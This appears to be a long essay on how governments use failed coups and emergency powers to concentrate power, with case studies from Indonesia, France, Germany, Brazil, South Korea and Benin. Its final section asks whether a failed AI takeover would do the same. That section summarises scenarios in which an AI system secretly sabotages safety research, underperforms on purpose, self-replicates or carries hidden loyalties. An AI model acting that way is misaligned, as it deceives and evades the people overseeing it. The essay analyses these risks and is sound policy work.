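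Even if irregular attempts help the leader, the people who suffer for them may not be the ones who made them. Turkey's opposition parties fought the coup in 2016, but some of their members of parliament went to prison. In Venezuela, traditional party politicians had advised against the radical strategy. An incumbent's claim that "the opposition" attempted a coup therefore needs the same scrutiny as a claim that an individual official did.

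### Indonesia: the general who won

An incumbent can survive a coup and still lose power because of it. On the night of 30 September 1965, Indonesian soldiers led by Lieutenant Colonel Untung of the presidential guard began an operation that killed six army generals, including the army's commander. The soldiers said they were protecting President Sukarno from a plot by the generals. But they also dissolved his cabinet and announced that a revolutionary council would take over, so scholars disagree about whether they meant to remove him. The operation is a borderline case under the definition of a failed coup.

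Major General Suharto, who commanded the army's strategic reserve, took charge of the army and defeated the movement in Jakarta in about a day. Sukarno wanted another general as temporary commander, but Suharto refused to let that general take over. Sukarno then put Suharto in charge of restoring order. Suharto used this authority to set up Kopkamtib, a security command that could arrest and interrogate people with little interference from the courts. Within weeks he was formally head of the army.

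The army blamed the Communist Party, some of whose leaders had been involved. Over the following months soldiers and civilian militias killed about half a million people, by most estimates. Almost none of the victims can have known about the operation, which a small group had planned in secret. The killings also destroyed the party, which Sukarno had relied on to balance the army.

On 11 March 1966 troops without insignia surrounded the palace during a cabinet meeting. President Sukarno left by helicopter, and three generals followed him to his residence at Bogor. There he signed an order for General Suharto to take all measures necessary for security and stability, and to protect the president's authority. Suharto banned the Communist Party the next day and arrested fifteen ministers a week later. That summer Indonesia's highest legislative body, from which the army had removed many members,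 confirmed the order, making it very hard for Sukarno to revoke. The same body made Suharto acting president in March 1967 and full president a year later. Kopkamtib, the army's emergency security command, lasted until 1988. The original of the March order is missing, and Indonesians still dispute its exact wording and how far the generals forced Sukarno to sign it.

Others had also saved Stevens while he was in hiding, but within five days he brought in Guinean troops and disarmed his own, so no Sierra Leonean commander could dictate terms to him. Sukarno had no comparable force, and Suharto controlled the investigation as well as the soldiers. Suharto could therefore learn who took part and decide whom to accuse, an advantage that usually goes to the incumbent.

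### Courts and legislatures that gain power

In Brazil and South Korea, power moved to judges, prosecutors and legislators, and the main defendant in each country was accused of what amounts to a self-coup. On 8 January 2023, supporters of Jair Bolsonaro, who had lost Brazil's 2022 presidential election, stormed Congress, the presidential palace and the Supreme Court. Supreme Court judge Alexandre de Moraes led the investigations, and in September 2025 a five-judge panel that included him sentenced Bolsonaro to 27 years in prison for plotting to stay in power. Critics objected that Moraes should not have judged the case, because prosecutors said the plotters had planned to kill him. The only dissenter, Luiz Fux, argued that the court had no jurisdiction over a former president. In South Korea, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on 3 December 2024. The National Assembly voted against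 it within hours and impeached him eleven days later, and the Constitutional Court removed him in April 2025. Yoon's lawyers disputed the authority of the agency that arrested him, and his party complained that only its rivals could nominate the special prosecutor. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes how hard it is to tell whether a justice system is applying the law equally to a leader or punishing him for political reasons. In South Korea, different bodies stopped Yoon, investigated him and removed him, so no single institution gained much. The objection to Moraes is more serious than the South Korean complaints because he led the investigations, judged the case and was an alleged victim, though this doesn't mean that the evidence against Bolsonaro was weak.

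Nord and Lindberg say that a strong judiciary makes democratic breakdown less likely, while legislatures can do very little to halt a decline once it has started. The vote in Seoul is consistent with this, because they are describing gradual decline and Yoon tried to take power in one night. The vote shows that a legislature can stop a sudden attempt if its members can reach the chamber and soldiers don't prevent them from voting.

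### Benin since December 2025

On 7 December 2025, soldiers in Benin announced on state television that they had removed President Patrice Talon. Loyal troops defeated them within a day with help from Nigerian forces. The civilian government only "just" held on, according to allAfrica's *Coups in Africa*.

Benin's opposition was already at a disadvantage before the coup attempt, and it lost all its seats in parliament in the legislative election of January 2026, when two parties that supported Talon won every seat. Under an electoral code passed in 2024, a party needed 20 per cent of the vote in every constituency to win seats on its own. The main opposition party lost its presidential candidate in October 2025, when he failed to gather enough official sponsors. In November, three weeks before the attempt, parliament extended the terms of the president and of its own members from five years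 to seven and created a Senate. Talon did not stand again, and his finance minister, Romuald Wadagni, won the presidency in April 2026.

The rules existed before the coup attempt, so the attempt at most made them harder to challenge, since a party that protests against an election weeks after a mutiny risks looking like an ally of the mutineers. Anyone assessing the government's response should therefore concentrate on what it did after 7 December, particularly whom it arrested. The police detained soldiers, but also Candide Azannaï, a former defence minister who had become a critic of Talon. His arrest would be justified if the government has evidence that he took part. As in Sierra Leone, it also matters how long the foreign soldiers who helped the president stay, and whether they protect the state or him.

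The older rules still matter for judging the risk of another coup. In his allAfrica article on recent takeovers in Mali, Guinea, Burkina Faso, Niger and Gabon, Ernest Harsch found that disappointment with elected governments had helped the officers win popular support. In Mali, Guinea and Gabon, people widely believed that the government had rigged elections or broken term limits. If Harsch is right, a government that excludes its opponents may be giving future plotters an argument for a coup.

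### Telling a response from an older plan

Governments usually present their measures after a coup as a package, and a reasonable measure can make a self-serving one look better. It helps to ask three questions about each measure separately.

Old bills, failed votes and party programmes can show whether a measure was drafted before the coup, and so can lists of names that appear suspiciously soon afterwards. An early draft does not prove bad faith, since a government may have spent years asking for better control of army weapons before a mutiny showed the need for it. The reason the measure had not passed earlier is more revealing. If a court or an opposition party had blocked it on its merits, and the only change is that its opponents are now afraid to object, the government is using the coup as leverage.

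One way to check whether a measure affects the plotters is to imagine that it had been in force the day before the attempt. Disarming a disloyal battalion would have made the coup harder, but adding twelve judges to a court would not. A measure can also help to punish the plotters afterwards, and Venezuela's government could argue that it needed the new judges for this because the old court had let four generals go. But even if that ruling was wrong, correcting it did not require two new judges in every chamber, including those that did not hear criminal cases.

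An assessment of who gains from an emergency measure should cover the next several years as well as the next few weeks. Almost any effective measure after a failed coup helps the incumbent stay in office, so a gain for him proves little by itself. A better test is whether he would accept his opponents having the same power. It also matters whether people other than the plotters lose something they can't easily get back.

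| Measure | Older than the attempt? | Would it have hindered the plotters? | Who gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guinean troops in Sierra Leone | Partly, since Stevens already had Guinean bodyguards | Yes | Stevens |
| Sierra Leone's executive presidency | The republic was, but the executive presidency was new | No | Stevens |
| Venezuela's purge of officers | No clear sign of it | Yes, if those officers took part | Chávez |
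| Venezuela's enlarged court | No, but the government had replaced many judges in 1999 | No | The governing coalition |
| Indonesia's order of 11 March 1966 | No | No, they had lost five months earlier | Suharto |
| Benin's seven-year terms | Yes, by three weeks | No | The next president and the parliamentary majority |

The answers to these questions don't always agree. No one has shown that the plan to enlarge Venezuela's court predated the 2002 coup, but a larger court would not have stopped the coup, and it gave the coalition control of an institution that had been able to refuse it. A measure can therefore be opportunistic even if it was conceived only after the attempt. Suharto's case shows that the questions apply to whoever is gaining power, who may be a general or a judge rather than the president.

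A government acting in good faith can make its measures easier to judge by introducing them in two stages. It can immediately adopt those that would have hindered the plotters, and leave changes to the constitution or the highest court until after the next election. If it says those changes can't wait, it should be able to explain what they would stop another group of plotters from doing in the meantime.

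## Ending emergency rule

President Charles de Gaulle of France took exceptional powers on 23 April 1961 to defeat a coup attempt in Algeria. The attempt collapsed three days later, but he kept the powers until 29 September. In Germany, General Hans von Seeckt received executive power during Hitler's failed putsch of November 1923, and within about three months he asked to give it up. Both men eventually gave up their powers, although no fixed date or court order required them to.

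### France in 1961

Algeria was legally part of France, and a war over its independence had begun in 1954. Four retired generals, Maurice Challe, Edmond Jouhaud, André Zeller and Raoul Salan, wanted to stop de Gaulle from abandoning Algeria. Their putsch lasted from 21 to 26 April, according to EPFL's *Algiers putsch of 1961*. They seized Algiers and detained the senior officials there and a government minister.

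On 22 April the government declared a state of emergency under existing statutes. Chevallier (1962), in *L'article 16 de la Constitution Française*, takes this as a sign that nobody yet planned to go further. The next day de Gaulle invoked Article 16 of the constitution, which requires both a grave and immediate threat to the country's institutions, independence, territory or international commitments and an interruption in the regular functioning of the constitutional authorities. The president must consult the prime minister, the heads of both chambers and the Constitutional Council, which reviews laws, but he need not follow their advice. His measures must aim to get the constitutional authorities working again as soon as possible. Parliament meets by right, and he cannot dissolve the National Assembly.

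The second condition was doubtful, because the government and parliament in Paris were still working. The Constitutional Council got around this by finding that the authorities could not function "in a regular manner", although the article requires an interruption. Chevallier points out that the council could have found an interruption in Algeria, and he thinks it loosened the test on purpose. The looser wording mattered later, because a bombing campaign can disturb the regular work of a state for years without interrupting it.

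De Gaulle issued sixteen general decisions under the article, ten of them by 4 May. They raised the normal limit on police custody from five days to fifteen and let the government intern people who took part in subversion or encouraged it. They also set penalties for disloyal officials and soldiers, banned some publications and created two military tribunals. In June he made it easier to remove soldiers and police officers, and let the army promote men who had served only half the usual time. He issued none between 17 June and 8 September.

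All sixteen measures dealt with the consequences of the putsch, and Chevallier praises de Gaulle for not using the occasion to legislate on related matters, such as the administration of Algeria. Turkey's decrees after 2016 were much broader. Critics mainly fault de Gaulle for keeping his emergency powers too long.

Some of de Gaulle's critics had expected worse. In *De la Ve... à la dictature*, Rosenfeld (1961) warned on 6 May that de Gaulle had taken all the powers of government and parliament and could even change the constitution. In *Proposition de loi constitutionnelle tendant à abroger l'article 16*, a bill to repeal Article 16, the senator Marcilhacy (1961) conceded that one could call de Gaulle's use of it "moderate and paternal". But he thought that the power, or even the threat of its return, turned citizens into subjects, and that only foreign war and invasion could excuse it.

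### Nobody could make him stop

Parliament sat in ordinary session until late July. De Gaulle had told it to carry on as normal, except where his Article 16 measures were concerned. In late August its members decided to meet again to discuss farming, relying on their right to sit while the article was in force. De Gaulle answered in a letter of 31 August that they could talk but that passing laws would be unconstitutional. He noted that the situation had been much less tense when they adjourned in July, and said that a pressing national danger did not seem to be their reason for returning. His own powers depended on a grave and immediate threat, so the easing of tension was at least as good an argument for giving up those powers.

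On 12 September, 72 deputies tabled a motion of censure against the government. The assembly's president, Jacques Chaban-Delmas, asked the Constitutional Council whether the motion was allowed, and the council replied that it had no jurisdiction. He then rejected the motion himself. In normal times, the assembly risks being dissolved if it brings down a government. Article 16 protects it from the president by ruling out dissolution, and Chaban-Delmas reasoned that deputies therefore could not vote a censure outside their ordinary sessions. Chevallier agreed, because otherwise a government would be easier to overthrow in an emergency than in normal times.

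By Chaban-Delmas's reasoning, a censure motion might still be possible in the next ordinary session, which was due to open on 3 October. De Gaulle gave up his Article 16 powers on 29 September. He gave no reasons in the decision, but said in a speech a few days later that the alarm seemed to have faded. Chevallier is certain that the unrest in parliament influenced him.

De Gaulle had some grounds for the delay. Terrorists were still active and nearly killed him, and he may have wanted time to restore discipline in the army. But Chevallier concluded that the constitutional authorities could have worked normally from the moment the rebels surrendered, and that de Gaulle had kept his emergency powers in force for abnormally long. Chevallier was not an opponent, and also argued that the constitution made the president the proper interpreter of those powers.

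### Courts that outlived the emergency

The decision of 29 September ended the use of Article 16 after 159 days, but a second decision that day kept several measures in force. The state of emergency, the internment powers, the ban on certain publications and the special rules of criminal procedure were to continue for another 289 days, until 15 July 1962, unless a law provided otherwise. The two military tribunals were to continue until parliament passed a law setting an end date.

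Chevallier accepted the extension for the tribunals, arguing that a special court's power runs out as it finishes its cases. He condemned it for internment, publications and criminal procedure because these measures removed ordinary protections, which only parliament could do once the constitution applied normally again. He thought the government should have proposed bills, even though parliament would probably have passed them easily.

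The tribunals had been controversial from the start. Tribune socialiste (1961) objected in May that two existing courts, a military tribunal and the assize court, already had jurisdiction to try the generals. It noted that a jury would decide the case in the assize court, and that juries do not always give governments the verdict they want.

Rubin de Servens and others challenged the second tribunal before the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, which ruled on 2 March 1962. Guillaumin reproduces the judgment in *La justiciabilité des actes de l'administration*. The judges held that de Gaulle's decision to invoke Article 16 was a political "act of government", so courts could not review its legality or how long it stayed in force. The status of the measures he took under Article 16 depended on their subject, and he acted as a legislator in matters that the constitution reserves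 for parliament. Creating a court was one of these matters, so his decision to set up the tribunal had the status of a law and an administrative court could not hear the challenge.

Seven months later, in the Canal case of October 1962, the Conseil d'État reviewed a similar measure and annulled it. In June de Gaulle had replaced the first tribunal, which had spared Salan's life, with a new Military Court of Justice, this time relying on a law that voters had approved by referendum in April. The Conseil held that this law had only let him use his rule-making power in an unusual field and had not made him a legislator, so the judges could review the result. André Canal, whom the new court had sentenced to death, escaped execution. Whether courts can review a president's emergency measure may therefore depend on the legal basis he chooses, even if the measure's effect on the defendant is the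 same.

Parliament undercut this victory in January 1963 by giving the annulled measure the force of law and setting up a permanent State Security Court, which lasted until 1981. Governments can keep sending special courts new cases or replace them with similar courts, though Chevallier had expected such courts to run out of work.

### What the 2008 amendment would have changed

France amended Article 16 in 2008 so that someone outside the executive would examine whether emergency powers were still needed. After 30 days, the president of either chamber, 60 deputies or 60 senators can ask the Constitutional Council whether the conditions for those powers still hold, according to Vie publique's *Les pouvoirs exceptionnels définis par l'article 16 de la Constitution*. After 60 days, the council must examine the question without being asked. The constitution still sets no maximum duration, and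 no president since de Gaulle has used the article.

If these rules had applied in 1961, the 72 deputies who later signed the censure motion would have been enough to request a review as early as 23 May. The automatic review would have come on 22 June, eight weeks after the putsch ended. A finding against de Gaulle then could have shortened the emergency by 99 days.

But the council might have found in his favour, since its own loose test from April let him cite terrorism. Its opinion is also public but not binding. Chevallier thought in 1962 that political pressure would stop any president from defying a published opinion against him. That is plausible if the president needs votes and faces a free press, but less plausible if he has just closed the newspapers.

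### Germany in 1923 and 1924

The German republic was already under emergency rule before Hitler's putsch. In September 1923 the Bavarian government gave Gustav von Kahr near-dictatorial powers, in defiance of Berlin. President Friedrich Ebert responded by declaring a national state of emergency under Article 48 of the constitution and giving executive power to his defence minister. When Hitler launched the putsch in Munich on the evening of 8 November, Ebert transferred that power to Seeckt, the head of the army. Bavarian police stopped the putschists the next day.

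Seeckt was a worrying choice because he had little love for the republic and had considered leading an authoritarian government himself in the preceding weeks. He could now restrict the press and public meetings throughout the country, and he soon banned the Nazi and Communist parties. Yet in February 1924 he advised Ebert to end the military emergency, and it ended at the start of March. Some restrictions continued for several months under civilian control. The military emergency, which had begun in September, lasted about as long as Article 16 did in France.

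Seeckt found it easy to give up his emergency powers because the crisis had eased. A new currency had ended hyperinflation, and the Communist rising in Hamburg had failed. The most important change for him was probably that he had regained authority over his troops in Bavaria. The army's commander there had sided with Kahr against Berlin, but both men resigned in February.

The power was also becoming a burden on the army. Seeckt's officers had to censor newspapers and supervise civilian officials, and they quarrelled with elected state governments. An election was coming in the spring, and an army still policing political meetings would have been drawn into the campaign. Seeckt wanted the army to be independent of the political parties, partly because it was easier for him to control that way.

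President Ebert had also granted Seeckt the power and could take it back, and parliament could demand an end to the measures under Article 48. Seeckt had no party to govern through. He could have kept the power against Ebert's will only by overthrowing him, and he had just seen what happened to a general in Bavaria who disobeyed his superiors. In Indonesia, by contrast, President Sukarno no longer had the force to take back Suharto's emergency command, which lasted until 1988.

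Another German emergency power that winter ended more dependably. In December 1923 parliament passed an enabling act that let the cabinet make laws by decree until 15 February 1924. The cabinet used it for drastic financial measures, and it lapsed on schedule without anyone having to judge whether the crisis was over or persuade a general to resign.

Article 48 had no such limit. On 28 February 1933, President Paul von Hindenburg used it to suspend basic rights after a fire in the parliament building, and the decree stayed in force until the Nazi regime fell in 1945. The constitutional text was the same as in 1924, but in 1933 the people who would have had to end the emergency powers were benefiting from them.

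### How temporary powers last

Emergency powers last most easily when they continue unless somebody acts to end them. Johnson argues in *Permanent Emergency* that constitutions specify how an emergency begins in far more detail than how it must end. A renewal requirement helps only if each renewal is a real decision. Israel has been under a declared state of emergency since 1948, although its parliament has to extend it regularly. Parliament keeps doing so partly because other legal measures are valid only during an emergency and would have to be replaced if it ended, and more rules come to depend on the emergency the longer it lasts.

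A government can also end an emergency but keep some of its powers. After the terrorist attacks of 2015, France declared a 12-day emergency and then extended it for two years. Shortly before it expired in 2017, parliament moved several of the emergency powers into ordinary law, including powers to restrict people's movements and close places of worship. Turkey did much the same with Law 7145. Parliament has at least approved such a law, and the law may address a continuing danger. But the government can now use these powers without showing that an emergency exists.

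A government can also prolong emergency rule by replacing the old emergency with a new one. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Autocratization and States of Emergency in Comparative Perspective*, published in 2026, describes how Hungary's government moved from an emergency over migration to one over Covid-19 and then one over the war in Ukraine. Some of them overlapped, and the powers often had little to do with the crisis that justified them. Someone reviewing each emergency separately might have found that its danger was real, but would have missed that Hungary had been under emergency rule continuously since 2015.

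The opposition might not reverse any of this when it wins. In Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019), the political scientists Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney note that new leaders trying to secure their own position have less reason to restore the old limits.

### Whether emergencies cause democratic decline

*Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2020) provides the most direct statistical evidence. It studied 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that they were 75 per cent more likely to decline under a state of emergency. This is a relative increase, so most emergencies could still pass without a decline. For example, if 4 in 100 democracies without an emergency began to decline over some period, the finding would imply about 7 in 100 with one.

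The first version of the study, *When Democracy has a Fever* (Lührmann and Rooney 2019), put the increase at 59 per cent for the same number of countries and the same years. Both versions found an increase, but the different estimates suggest that its size depends a good deal on how Lührmann and Rooney set up the analysis.

Lührmann and Rooney compared an emergency to a fever, which can be a symptom of a serious illness and also make it worse. Emergency powers may not be the only reason that democracy declines when a government declares an emergency. A coup attempt or a wave of violence may damage a democracy and also lead its government to declare an emergency. A leader who already wants to weaken the courts also has more reason to declare one. The statistical model controlled for economic development and inequality, but a leader's intentions are much harder to measure.

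Comparing kinds of emergency can help separate these explanations. Peltz did this in *The abuse of emergency provisions* for consolidated democracies between 1973 and 2018. Democratic decline was associated with emergencies declared over domestic man-made events, but not with those declared over natural disasters. If the powers alone caused the decline, it should have followed natural disaster emergencies too.

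This is evidence against the simplest causal explanation, but it doesn't show that emergency powers are harmless. They may be dangerous only when the government can plausibly use them against rivals, as it can after a failed coup. Peltz also found less abuse where the highest court was independent, opposition parties could investigate the government and the emergency clause was better designed. That would be hard to explain if emergencies were only a symptom. But such countries may also elect leaders who are less inclined to abuse power, so the question remains partly open. A better test would compare governments that declared an emergency after surviving a coup attempt with governments that survived similar attempts and didn't declare one.

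In their 2019 summary, Lührmann and Rooney also reported that democracy collapsed in 86 per cent of the declines that coincided with an emergency. Nord and Lindberg found a similar figure, almost 82 per cent, for episodes of decline since 1994, with or without an emergency. The two studies cover different periods, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that an emergency may matter more for whether a decline begins than for how it ends.

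The Israel Democracy Institute's comparison covers South Korea, India, Hungary, Venezuela and Turkey, each of which had been a democracy for at least 15 years before its decline began. It found that emergency powers played a significant part in every case. Because the comparison includes only countries that declined, it can't show how often emergencies are harmless, and it acknowledges that many democracies have come through them safely. It is more useful for showing that a count of declared emergencies can miss similar powers granted by ordinary law. In 2000, for example, Venezuela's parliament passed a law that let Hugo Chávez issue 49 decrees with the force of legislation. This worked much like an emergency, though the constitution did not call it one.

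The evidence makes it reasonable to treat a long emergency after a coup attempt as a risk in itself, even if the incumbent had good reasons to declare it. But a country might have become less democratic even without an emergency. In Turkey, the emergency and the government's years-old conflict with its opponents probably both contributed to democratic decline.

### Making renewal harder each time

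Bruce Ackerman, an American constitutional lawyer, proposed a way to stop renewal from becoming routine in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004). He was thinking of terrorist attacks, but the scheme could also be used after a coup. The president may act alone for a week or two while the legislature considers the matter. A simple majority can then approve the emergency for two months. The first renewal needs 60 per cent, the next 70 per cent and every later one 80 per cent, and each lasts two months. In a chamber of 100 members who all vote, the number who can block it falls at every stage:

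| Decision | Votes needed | Members who can block it |
|---|---|---|
| First approval | 51 | 50 |
| First renewal, 60 per cent | 60 | 41 |
| Second renewal, 70 per cent | 70 | 31 |
| Every later renewal, 80 per cent | 80 | 21 |

After about six months, the government needs the consent of opposition politicians who want to replace it. It can probably get this in a real and continuing crisis, because few politicians want to be blamed for the next attack. South Africa's constitution has a milder version, in which a majority of the National Assembly can grant the first extension but later ones need 60 per cent.

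Under Ackerman's rules, Turkey's emergency would have ended about 20 months earlier than it did. The governing party and the nationalist party that supported the emergency had together won 357 of parliament's 550 seats, or 65 per cent. They could have approved the emergency in July 2016 and renewed it once in September, but a second renewal in November would have required 385 votes, 28 more than they had. The referendum on the presidency would therefore not have taken place under emergency rule. But the cabinet had dismissed most of its targets by November, so rising majorities need to be combined with another rule that limits the damage in the first weeks.

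The threshold for renewing emergency rule should also be a share of all seats, including those of absent or imprisoned members. Suppose a renewal needs 70 per cent and 69 of 100 members support it. If police detain two opponents and only members present are counted, the government has 69 votes out of 98, which is just over 70 per cent, and the renewal passes.

Ackerman's scheme has other weaknesses. In Benin's present parliament, where the president's supporters hold every seat, no majority requirement would restrain him. A small minority could also block a renewal that the country needs, or demand an unrelated favour in exchange for its votes. Making emergencies harder to renew also makes it more attractive to copy the powers into ordinary law by simple majority, as France did in 2017. A drafter could address this by requiring the same rising majorities for any law that continues an emergency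 power.

### Whether law can bind an executive in a crisis

Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, two American law professors, think that such schemes expect too much of law. In *The Executive Unbound* (2011), they argue that the executive acts before legislators and judges do and knows more. Because legislators and judges also fear being blamed if they obstruct a necessary measure, they grant wide powers or leave the executive's choices alone. Posner and Vermeule think that politics restrains a president instead, because he wants to be re-elected and needs the public to believe him when he says that a danger is real.

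American experience gives them some support. Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976 so that it could end emergencies by a vote of both chambers. Since a Supreme Court ruling in 1983, the president has been able to veto such a decision, and overriding him takes two thirds of both chambers. In a chamber of 100, 34 members can therefore keep an emergency going, whereas 21 could end it under the last stage of Ackerman's scheme. Congress voted in 2019 to end Donald Trump's emergency on the Mexican border, but he vetoed the resolution and the House of Representatives could not override him.

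Vermeule also argued in a 2006 essay that Ackerman's proposal is self-defeating. Ackerman wants rising majorities because he expects frightened politicians to give away too much power. Vermeule replied that such politicians would not adopt the scheme, or would evade it when the crisis came. This is a good objection to writing the rules during a panic, but a weaker one to writing them beforehand, when nobody knows which party will be in office.

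Two other American lawyers answered *The Executive Unbound* directly. Aziz Huq argued in 2012 that law and politics can't be neatly separated, because legal rules decide who gets a vote or controls the money. For example, Congress stopped President Barack Obama from closing the prison at Guantánamo Bay by restricting the funds for moving prisoners. Richard Pildes argued in the same year that presidents obey the law partly because breaking it hurts them politically. If voters and officials care whether an act is legal, a clear rule makes it easier for them to object.

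Posner and Vermeule are right about much of what happened in France. No court would review how long Article 16 lasted, and political pressure seems to have ended it. But the law created opportunities for that pressure, because Article 16 kept the assembly in existence and the constitution required a new session in October whether de Gaulle wanted one or not. South Korea in 2024 is a stronger case for Huq and Pildes. Under its constitution, the president must lift martial law if a majority of the National Assembly asks him to. Soldiers and officials deciding whom to obey that night could look for a specific vote, and President Yoon gave way within hours.

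Relying on politics alone is also risky after a failed coup, because public opinion restrains a leader only if people can learn what he is doing and organise against it. An emergency often restricts the press and public meetings first, as Turkey's did before its referendum. Legal limits are most needed to protect these freedoms, so that public opinion could restrain the leader where the law does not. Neither legal limits nor public opinion will hold back a leader who controls the army and the courts and no longer fears elections.

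### Signs that a temporary measure is becoming permanent

- The government stops using its powers but does not give them up. De Gaulle issued no general decision for almost twelve weeks in the summer of 1961.
- Officials call the situation calm when they want to limit parliament and dangerous when somebody asks about their own powers.
- The reason for the emergency changes while the powers stay the same, as when one crisis in Hungary gave way to another.
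- Parliament renews the emergency without new evidence, or in words copied from the previous renewal.
- Other laws or agencies come to depend on the emergency, so that officials describe ending it as a legal problem.
- The decision that ends the emergency also extends some of its measures, especially if they have no final date.
- Special courts receive cases that have nothing to do with the coup attempt.
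- The government proposes to move emergency powers into ordinary law shortly before they expire, when there is little time for debate.
- Nobody outside the executive has a fixed date on which to decide whether the emergency should continue.

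## Whether a failed AI takeover would concentrate power

No government has yet had to respond to a failed AI takeover. The claim that one would concentrate power therefore relies on an argument and on a comparison with coups. The argument has five premises:

1. The attempt is visible, so most people accept that the danger was real.
2. The danger continues after the defeat, because copies of the AI system or others like it may remain.
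3. Only a few people can judge how great the remaining danger is.
4. The response must be fast and partly secret, which favours the executive over parliaments and courts.
5. The tools for containing a dangerous AI system (control of computing power, surveillance, and limits on who may use the best models) are also tools for ruling people.

If all five premises are true, whoever directs the containment gains powers that others find hard to refuse or take back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that evidence for one step towards a catastrophe doesn't support the whole path. Likewise, evidence for one of these premises doesn't support all five. The paper also calls a loss of human influence permanent only when people have no realistic way to restore it. By that standard, a government that seizes every large data centre for a year has not gained lasting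 control if voters and courts can still make it give them back.

Planners can easily overlook the connection between a rogue AI system and a power grab by humans. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) treats loss of control and concentration of power as separate classes of crisis. Only its power-concentration scenarios vary in whether the people using AI have the authority to do so. A government that prepared for each class separately might never consider who could abuse the response to a rogue system.

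### Whether people would see the attempt

An AI system that took over power stations or military drones would be as visible as a coup attempt. But a developer might stop an attempt inside its own data centres, and the public would have little evidence of it beyond the developer's account, as with a coup plot alleged by a government.

*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-writers, describes such a case. Agent-4, an AI system at a fictional American company called OpenBrain, secretly sabotages safety research so that it can design a successor loyal to itself. It doesn't attack anyone or try to escape. Researchers become suspicious when they add random noise to Agent-4 and it gets better at some safety tasks, as if it had been doing them badly on purpose. Probes of its internal activity also keep detecting thoughts about deception and takeover, but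 the probes are known for false alarms.

After a whistleblower leaks the researchers' memo, a committee of company and government representatives votes 6 to 4 to slow down. After a coup attempt, people who have seen the evidence rarely have that much room for disagreement.

A hidden takeover attempt could still concentrate power, because a leader could decide what the public hears about it. A visible attempt would give him public support for strong measures. So the first premise affects how he would justify new powers more than whether he could get them.

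### Whether the danger would continue

Police can arrest the leaders of a failed coup, but an AI system may be harder to contain because it can run in many places at once. In *AI 2027*, safety testers find that Agent-2, an earlier and weaker system, might be able to hack into servers, install copies of itself and evade detection, though their tests do not show that it would try to.

Other systems may share the flaw that led to the attempt. When OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4, it builds a more transparent replacement with largely the same training. The replacement is also misaligned, meaning it has goals its developers did not intend. The leading Chinese company suspects its own system has the same problem. A government in this position could truthfully say that shutting down one system had not removed the cause.

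It could also say that a copy might still be running somewhere, which is as hard to disprove as the Turkish government's claim that hidden Gülen supporters remained in office. But a copy of an advanced system needs a lot of computing power to do much. *AI 2027* estimates that if the United States and China paused AI development, a secret cluster with 5 per cent of the earlier computing power could do research only about 5 per cent as fast. It also predicts that hidden clusters would matter more over time, so this reasoning supports a continuing search more than panic.

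Investigators can also test a captured AI system in ways they can't test a colonel. OpenBrain's researchers take frozen versions of Agent-4 from successive weeks, isolate them, and ask each the same questions about its research. Because the versions can't coordinate their answers, they contradict one another. If real investigators could do this, a parliament could request the transcripts or have its own experts repeat the test when the executive claims that the danger remains.

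### Secrecy, speed and permanent emergency

Rozenshtein (2025) argues for the third and fourth premises in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota who once worked on national security at the U.S. Justice Department, expects AI crises to give American presidents emergency powers that never end.

Presidents get emergency powers from the Constitution and from laws passed by Congress, and courts usually defer to presidents who use them. Some rulings have gone against presidents, including several on the detention of terrorism suspects after 2001. Rozenshtein thinks these powers have been limited mainly because wars and other crises end. He thinks AI removes this limit because it lets hostile states find weaknesses and attack faster than defenders can respond, so the threat never recedes.

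Rozenshtein imagines a foreign state using AI to attack the power grid, banks or water supply. Within hours the president invokes emergency laws, and the government's own AI systems start to monitor all network traffic and screen financial transactions. The crisis may pass in 48 hours, but the monitoring continues, and the next emergency adds to it. Congress reacts too late to stop this. Outsiders also face what the law professor Ashley Deeks calls a "double black box", in which nobody can fully explain how the AI system reached its decisions, and official secrecy hides what it did. Rozenshtein adds that the president's own AI systems may soon help decide what counts as an emergency.

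His example differs from a failed AI takeover because a hostile state is still hostile after its attack fails, whereas engineers may be able to repair or permanently shut down a rogue system. His explanation also overstates AI's role. He says himself that more than 40 national emergencies were already in force in the United States, so presidents evidently didn't need a perpetual threat to keep emergencies going. This makes his prediction more believable, but it suggests that weak rules for ending emergencies are as much a cause as the technology.

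Speed doesn't always favour the president either. In another of Rozenshtein's examples, an American military AI system detects a foreign probe of the electrical grid at 3:47 in the morning and disables the attacker's military networks within minutes. An officer learns of it at 3:51 and the president finds out at breakfast, so neither the president nor Congress has any say. When decisions take seconds, power belongs to whoever wrote the system's standing instructions. After a failed AI takeover, though, there would be strong pressure to stop giving AI systems such instructions.

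Most decisions that concentrate power don't have to be made within minutes. Somebody may have to cut the electricity to a data centre that quickly, but deciding who will own the computers afterwards can wait for a vote, as President Aquino's emergency powers did in 1989.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives a reason to doubt that waiting will always be so easy. It argues that AI could produce a century of technological progress in ten years, while people would still need as long as ever to read, argue and vote. It imagines the twentieth century at ten times its real speed, so that the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to choose his response. At that rate, a 90-day emergency like Turkey's first one would span about two and a half years' worth of technological change. By the time parliament held its scheduled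 review, the systems it had authorised might no longer exist.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) recommends that governments write emergency plans in advance for a loss of control and build safeguards against official misuse at the same time, because legal and institutional safeguards can take years to set up.

### How containment becomes control

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar provide most of the support for the fifth premise in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They start from the fact that even a dictator depends on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse to obey him. They identify three ways in which advanced AI could free a leader from this dependence:

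- **Singular loyalty.** A leader replaces people with AI systems that obey only him.
- **Secret loyalty.** Someone builds AI systems that appear to serve the public but secretly serve a small group. These systems can then pass on the same loyalty to the next generation that they help to design.
- **Exclusive access.** Only a few people can use the most capable systems, which could help them plan a takeover, design weapons or break into military computers.

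All three risks require AI far more capable than anything available when Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar wrote, and the two kinds of loyalty matter only once governments or armies rely on AI. Their paper is about people who use AI to seize power, not the aftermath of an AI system's own attempt. But the obvious safety measures after such an attempt could increase all three risks.

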